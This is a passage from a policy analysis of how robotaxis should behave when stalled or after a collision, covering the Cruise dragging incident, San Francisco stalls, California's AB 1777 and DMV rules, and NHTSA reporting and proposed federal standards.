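This is the strongest objection, and in many situations it is correct. Tandon and colleagues explain that a car that moves less interacts less with its surroundings and has fewer opportunities to hit something. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives the example of a car whose main power supply fails and whose backup then fails or runs out, so the driving system can no longer work. Stopping the car in its path is better than letting it coast and possibly hit something.

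The drag supports this objection, since the Cruise car did harm by moving again after it had stopped. Staying still is a good default after a collision, and under the invented numbers it is the better choice unless it would be very harmful or there is almost certainly nobody under the car.

Stopping works less well as a default for every other kind of trouble. Tandon and colleagues point out that it depends on other people being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle. Drivers on a quiet street can go around it, but an ambulance on a narrow street may not be able to, and a driver on an expressway may not have time. They also describe several driverless cars that followed a cautious rule and pulled over during severe weather in Austin in 2024, but stopped in poor places and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

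A better default would depend on why the car needs a fallback. After a collision, it should stay put and ask for help. If it has only lost its connection and its driving system still works, it should leave the traffic lane soon and without braking hard. If the driving system has failed completely, a controlled stop in the lane may be all it can do. These rules would still be wrong in some cases, but the car would no longer respond to hitting a pedestrian the same way it responds to losing its connection.

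### Did complaints about stalls encourage the pull-over?

By October 2023, San Francisco officials had complained for months about robotaxis that blocked streets, buses and fire engines, which gave the companies a strong reason to get their cars out of traffic quickly. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise "possibly" programmed the immediate pull-over in response to this criticism. In his longer analysis, he also presents this only as something "one can imagine".

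Any link between the pull-over rule and public complaints is conjecture. Koopman says the redacted investigation report gives no reason for the pull-over design beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. He cites no internal message, design document or witness that connects the rule to complaints.

The idea is plausible because a stopped robotaxi quickly leads to videos, angry drivers and calls from the city, while the danger of moving after a crash stays hidden until someone is under a car. Managers who judged their fallback by the number of complaints would therefore tend to overestimate *h* and underestimate *p*. Advice from critics can have the same effect. For the stall in North Beach, Tandon and colleagues recommend that disabled cars pull over to a safe area before stopping. This is sensible after a network fault, but a developer who applied it to every kind of event would have a rule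 close to Cruise's.

The design also has ordinary engineering reasons behind it. ISO's standard and Smith's proposed minimum requirement both favor stopping outside the traffic lanes, and Cruise was already describing such a policy for technical problems in 2022. The general policy therefore existed well before the protests of summer 2023, although Cruise's cars were already drawing complaints by then in 2022. It is unclear when Cruise extended the policy to collisions. Dated design records would show whether it did so because of the complaints, but Cruise does not appear to have published any.

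Even if Koopman is right, the city's complaints would not excuse the rule. Officials wanted robotaxis to stop blocking streets, but Cruise could have moved its cars promptly after network faults and still kept them in place after collisions. With *H* at 100 and a 1-in-10 chance that a person was underneath, moving at once would have been the better choice only if ten minutes in the lane did more harm than blocking an ambulance. The Cruise car was empty, and there is no sign that it was blocking an ambulance when it began to pull over.

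## What the rules now ask of a stopped robotaxi

California now sets time limits for robotaxi companies to answer a fire crew and to order their cars out of an emergency area. California and the federal government still let each company decide whether a car in trouble should stop in its lane, pull over or stay where it is.

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777), by San Francisco assemblymember Phil Ting, on September 27, 2024 (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, 2024). The DMV then revised its own regulations to apply the law and add other requirements. The revisions were approved on April 28, 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions applied immediately. Those on emergencies took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle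 regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). The DMV enforces the rules mainly through the permits that companies need to operate.

### A car that cannot reach help

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company running a commercial service to certify that it continuously monitors each driverless car and its communication link, using a redundant network. The company must also describe what the car can still do if the link weakens or fails, and which staff are responsible once the car has reached a minimal risk condition. The previous version required a link but no backup network.

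A second network might have shortened the stall in North Beach, unless the festival crowd had overloaded that one too. The regulations don't specify how independent the two networks must be. A second network would probably not have prevented Cruise's server outage of June 2022.

A company must now address slow connections in the *safety case* it submits with its application. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The company must state the average and maximum delay between its cars and its remote assistants, and explain how it tested that its operations can cope with them. Under these rules, Cruise would have had to consider slow connections before North Beach, although it would have learned little about a festival night from delays measured on ordinary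 days.

Most of these requirements make a company describe its fallback but do not require a particular result. The closest rule to a standard for where a car should stop applies when the driving system fails in a way that endangers people. The company must then describe how the car will reach a controlled stop, including how it will move a safe distance from the active lanes "to the extent practicable". A lost connection is not in itself a failure of the driving system, so this rule may not cover a car that stops in its lane whenever it loses its connection. The DMV can still refuse a testing permit if it finds an unreasonable risk, but it has not published a minimum standard for what a car must do without a connection.

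China may go further. Its draft mandatory standard for automated driving, which went to the authorities for approval in June 2026, would require the car's onboard system to handle a lost connection or failed remote help, according to press reports. The draft is not binding, and even if it takes effect in that form, it would prevent another stall like the one in Wuhan only if it also restricted where the car may stop. An onboard system can brake to a halt on an expressway without any connection, as the cars in Wuhan apparently did.

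### A company that answers too slowly

Since July 1, 2026, AB 1777 has required robotaxi companies to keep a free phone line for emergency officials and to answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice link through which nearby officials can reach a remote employee within 30 seconds. The DMV may not renew a permit or approve a larger operating area unless the company certifies that it complies. FindLaw reproduces the main section of the law.

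During the blackout of December 2025, dispatchers spent 156 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. If Waymo had answered each call at this rule's 30-second limit, they would have waited a total of 15.5 minutes.

However, neither the law nor the DMV's regulations set a deadline for resolving the problem once someone answers the call. They also differ on how much the person answering must know about the cars' situation. The law requires awareness of "all autonomous vehicles on public roads", which is hard to imagine for one person and a thousand cars. The DMV's regulations refer only to "the autonomous vehicle", presumably the one the caller is asking about.

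The 30-second limit also doesn't apply to requests from the cars, which caused most of the stops during the blackout. The company must tell the DMV how it assigns these requests and how it determines the number of assistants it needs, but the regulations set no minimum number of assistants and no maximum wait for these requests. In the earlier queue example, a company with fifteen assistants would have left cars waiting 20 minutes, yet it could have met this requirement by describing how it assigned requests and how it decided on fifteen assistants.

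A more useful rule would require a company to show that its staff could handle a blackout across its whole operating area. The safety case requirement nearly does this. A safety case must cover how the company tests its incident plans, for instance through simulations or dry runs, and may include the expected fleet size. The DMV could therefore ask for a blackout test without changing its regulations.

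The rules protect passengers less than emergency officials. The company must give passengers a way to communicate with its staff if a failure would endanger them or others, but the rule sets no time limit. A passenger stranded as Lu was on Wuhan's Third Ring Road could still wait half an hour for an explanation.

### A car in a crew's way

#### Moving one car

In 2023, San Francisco's crews often reached a remote employee who could not or would not let them move the car. AB 1777 requires the remote employee to be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The DMV's regulations use the same wording, with the three abilities joined by "or".

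The word "or" could weaken the rule, because a company might argue that being able to immobilize a car is enough. That doesn't help an engine crew when the car has already stopped in front of the station. The purpose of the law favors a broader reading, in which the employee can take whichever of the three actions the emergency requires. Under that reading, Waymo would have had to find a way to move the car that its attendant could not reverse behind Truck 5.

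If a car has an override system that lets someone at the scene take control, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. In April 2023, a Waymo representative refused to let firefighters move a car that was blocking a narrow road. Waymo could not lawfully refuse today if the car had an override and they needed to move it for an emergency. But neither the law nor the DMV's testing rules require every car to have an override, and a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals may be hard to move by hand.

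Full compliance would not have helped the crew on Post Street. The company has 30 seconds to answer under the rules, and the crew gave up on their preferred ladder position after waiting that long. The new limits are more useful for long blockages, such as when a Waymo car kept Station 2's engine from a medical call for eight minutes.

#### Clearing an area

Emergency officials, including police officers, firefighters and dispatchers, can now also send a company an *emergency geofencing message*, which identifies a place that its cars must leave or avoid. The message must include the restriction's initial length, which officials can extend if necessary. A company has 30 business days to set up the messaging arrangement after an official gives notice that they want to use it.

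California law gives companies two minutes to *issue direction* to their fleets but sets no deadline for the cars to leave an emergency zone. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* instead reports that companies must clear their cars from the zone within two minutes. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the draft regulations went beyond the law on this point, and the department changed its definition to match. The DMV does say that cars already inside a zone must exit, and that it can restrict or suspend a permit for violations.

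A deadline for sending the order is easier to enforce than a deadline for the car to leave, because the company controls when it sends the order, while traffic may delay the car. But the crew needs the street clear, and a car waiting for remote help may be unable to respond to the order. The company could then meet the two-minute limit while its car remained in front of the fire engine.

Geofencing works best for keeping more robotaxis from arriving at an emergency. An early message about the vehicle fire on Silver Avenue in August 2023 might have kept other robotaxis away, but it would not have prevented a Cruise car from running over a hose there. During the blackout, a message about the burning substation could have kept later cars away, though probably not the one firefighters found there when they arrived.

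#### Police notices

Police can now issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* when they see a driverless car violate a traffic law. The notice goes to the company and must at least identify the alleged violation and its date, time and place, according to CalMatters. This resolves SFMTA's 2023 complaint that officers could not ticket a car without a driver.

The notice is a report, not a fine. A summary by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), says the company must respond within 72 hours. KTVU describes the 72 hours more broadly, as a deadline for giving the DMV details of any incident, and reports a 24-hour deadline for serious cases marked for "priority review".

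In 2024, critics quoted by the trucking magazine Land Line said AB 1777 did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to pass it on. The DMV's regulations partly address this, since a company that violates them can lose its testing permit. Koopman told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company" and that keeping score might be enough to change its behavior. That depends on whether the DMV acts on the score.

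#### Outside California

California's AB 1777 does not cover the recent encounters in Dallas and Austin. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked developers for solutions but set no performance standard. A bill by Representative Kevin Mullin of California would create binding national rules. According to Fischer's *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026), the bill would require a hotline with a 30-second response, to be in place within 90 days of enactment, and would let officials close an area to driverless cars for up to 72 hours. Companies would have two minutes to comply, which may be stricter than California's rule, which allows two minutes to issue an order.

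The bill would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how the cars must support emergency crews, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. The standards could do more than the hotline because they could require a car to back out of a narrow street when a fire engine approaches, without anybody having to call.

### A car that moves after a crash

None of California's rules would clearly have prohibited the pull-over that dragged the pedestrian in October 2023. The DMV defines a minimal risk condition much as SAE International does. It does not require a car to stay put after hitting a person, or require a human to approve any movement.

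The rules on system failures even favor leaving the active lanes, for good reason. They don't apply to every collision, but a developer could easily apply the same preference after a crash, as Cruise did. An exception for any collision that may involve a person would make clear that the preference doesn't apply there.

The DMV can also raise the issue through the safety case, in which a company must argue that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The pull-over almost certainly did the last of these. The safety case must also have a section on the car's response after a crash, but the items listed for that section cover communication about the incident, support for the people involved and data collection. They do not include how the car decides whether to move. A company could therefore complete the list without mentioning that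 decision, although a careful reviewer might have asked Cruise about it.

Remote assistants must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. This requirement would hardly have helped on October 2, because the assistants had almost no time to act. A rule that the car must wait for their approval before moving again would have given them time to look.

The data recorder requirement also has a gap. A car in commercial service must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years, but the rule specifies no period after the collision. The rule would have preserved evidence of whether the Cruise car could have avoided the woman, but not necessarily of the pull-over, which began 1.83 seconds after the impact. Cruise did have data and video of the drag, but a regulator should not have to rely on a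 company choosing to record what happens after a collision.

#### Federal and international rules

NHTSA can order or oversee a recall once a fallback has proved dangerous, as it did with Cruise's software, but a recall covers only the cars with that defect. In March 2026, the agency announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for all automated driving systems. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says these requirements would become one or more federal safety standards, which must be practicable, be stated in objective terms, and have objective test procedures.

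A test for movement after a crash could meet those conditions. A tester could place a dummy against or under a stopped car, trigger the collision software, and check that the car stays still until a person clears it to move. The tester would also have to hide the dummy from some of the sensors, because a car that passes only when its sensors detect the dummy would not have protected the pedestrian in San Francisco.

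The *interim guidance* in the same notice has the narrower purpose of helping manufacturers apply for exemptions from existing safety standards, for instance for a car without manual controls. Under the new process, NHTSA can attach operating conditions to an exemption and change them as the technology develops or safety problems arise, so it could restrict an exempted fleet after a series of bad stops. According to Fischer, the robotaxi company Zoox received permission under this arrangement in July 2026 to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. These conditions would not apply to a robotaxi that meets all the standards, because it needs no exemption.

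NHTSA is preparing new safety guidance, which Fischer says will cover subjects including remote assistance, emergency crews and what happens after a crash. These are the right subjects, but companies would not be required to follow guidance as they would a standard.

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its regulation on automated driving and a matching global technical regulation on June 24, 2026. The United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favor. According to NHTSA's summary, the earlier draft covered how the system drives and interacts with its users, how the manufacturer tests it and manages safety, the safety case, and monitoring once the cars are in service. The draft guidance for the UN rules lists several acceptable ways to stop without prescribing one. A company with a rule like Cruise's would have to defend it in its safety case, and the outcome would depend on how closely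 the authorities examined it.

### Stalls that nobody has to report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order* requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. It does not require them to report a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes without touching anything. The order would cover many cars that stall and are then hit from behind, as some reportedly were in Wuhan.

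The order has been useful within its limits. Companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June 2025, when NHTSA's latest changes took effect, and the end of that year. NHTSA says its follow-up on reports under the revised order, which also covers driver-assistance systems, contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. Before the order, the agency learned of such crashes through the press, the police or voluntary disclosure, and it still learns of stalls largely in those ways. It is preparing a rule to make the reporting permanent, and it describes that rule as being about crashes too.

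California now requires companies to report some stalls. Depending on their permit, companies must report *vehicle immobilizations*, according to Covington. A company applying for its first commercial permit for a Level 4 system must also summarize its immobilizations over the previous 12 months.

The definition covers only a car that has stopped in an active travel lane, cannot continue driving, and must be retrieved or driven by a human, either in person or remotely. A *remote assistant* who sends the car advice is not a remote driver under the regulations, so a car that waits for advice and then drives on does not count, however long it waited.

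The CPUC used a broader definition for the blackout, counting any stop of at least two minutes in which the car needed outside help. The table applies the current definitions to earlier stalls and to a hypothetical one.

| Stall | NHTSA's crash order | DMV's "immobilization" | CPUC's "stoppage event" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's outage of June 28, 2022 | No | Yes, for cars that staff had to retrieve | Yes |
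| North Beach, August 11, 2023 | No | Probably not, since the cars drove on | Yes, for cars stopped for two minutes or more |
| Waymo cars in the blackout of December 20, 2025 | No, unless there was a crash | At most 63 of 1,593 stops | All 1,593 |
| A stalled car that another vehicle hits from behind | Yes, if the crash is of a reportable kind | Only if somebody has to retrieve or drive it | Yes, if it needs help and stays for two minutes |

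The DMV's definition would therefore leave out about 96% of the stops during the blackout. A company could also lower its count of immobilizations by replacing field visits with remote advice, even if its cars blocked traffic for just as long.

The narrow definition is easier to apply, because it is usually clear whether somebody had to collect a car, whereas Waymo says that it often takes an expert to determine whether a stopped car needed help. A long list of two-minute stops might also make the few that matter hard to find. Reporting how long each stop lasted and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a bus would solve that problem better than leaving out most of the stops.

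Companies must also report failures of the driving system. According to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, the December 2025 draft required these reports monthly for driverless tests and quarterly for commercial service. They replace the annual reports on "disengagements", when a car left automated mode. But the California DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the driving system from doing its job reliably. The stalls in North Beach and during the blackout might not have to be reported under this rule either, because an overloaded mobile network or a long queue for remote help is not obviously a malfunction in the car.

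Police notices could fill part of the gap when a stalled car breaks a traffic law, for instance by blocking an intersection. But an officer has to see the violation, and during a blackout many officers are busy directing traffic.

### Who may move or halt a fleet

San Francisco officials have wanted more control over the cars since at least 2023, when the fire department asked that the cars respond immediately to its crews' commands. The mayor, fire chief and police chief now support Mullin's bill. The companies have generally kept control of their vehicles and offered hotlines and training instead.

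Under AB 1777, officials decide which area the cars must leave, and the company carries out the order. This makes sense at a fire, because the crew knows which streets it needs and the company knows where its cars are.

The arrangement works less well in a citywide emergency. The law sets no maximum size for the area, so an official could perhaps have named the whole blacked-out part of San Francisco. But officials can order cars to leave or avoid an area, not to park. Hundreds of cars would have set off through dark intersections, and many would have sent new requests for help to already overloaded staff. It would have been better to order the cars to take no new passengers and park out of traffic at the first opportunity. AB 1777 doesn't provide for such an order, so in another blackout the mayor might still have to call Waymo's chief executive.

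The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, where and how fast its cars drive, and the weather they drive in. In August 2023 it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and it could now order such a cut. It can restrict a testing permit immediately only if there is an "imminent hazard", which requires a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured or that a severe injury will get worse. A defect like Cruise's pull-over rule would probably meet that definition, but a traffic jam would be harder to fit. These restrictions are also more useful in the days after an emergency than in its first hour.

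Federal law could override some of these state powers. On July 22, 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary automated-vehicle pilot program with "preemptive authority" to avoid differing state laws. He also asked for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing. Companies have a reasonable case for a single set of rules, since a car's fallback software should not have to change at a state border. But no federal rule yet sets how fast a company must answer a fire crew or clear a street. If Congress blocked California's rules before NHTSA had written its own, emergency crews could lose the time limits they gained in July.
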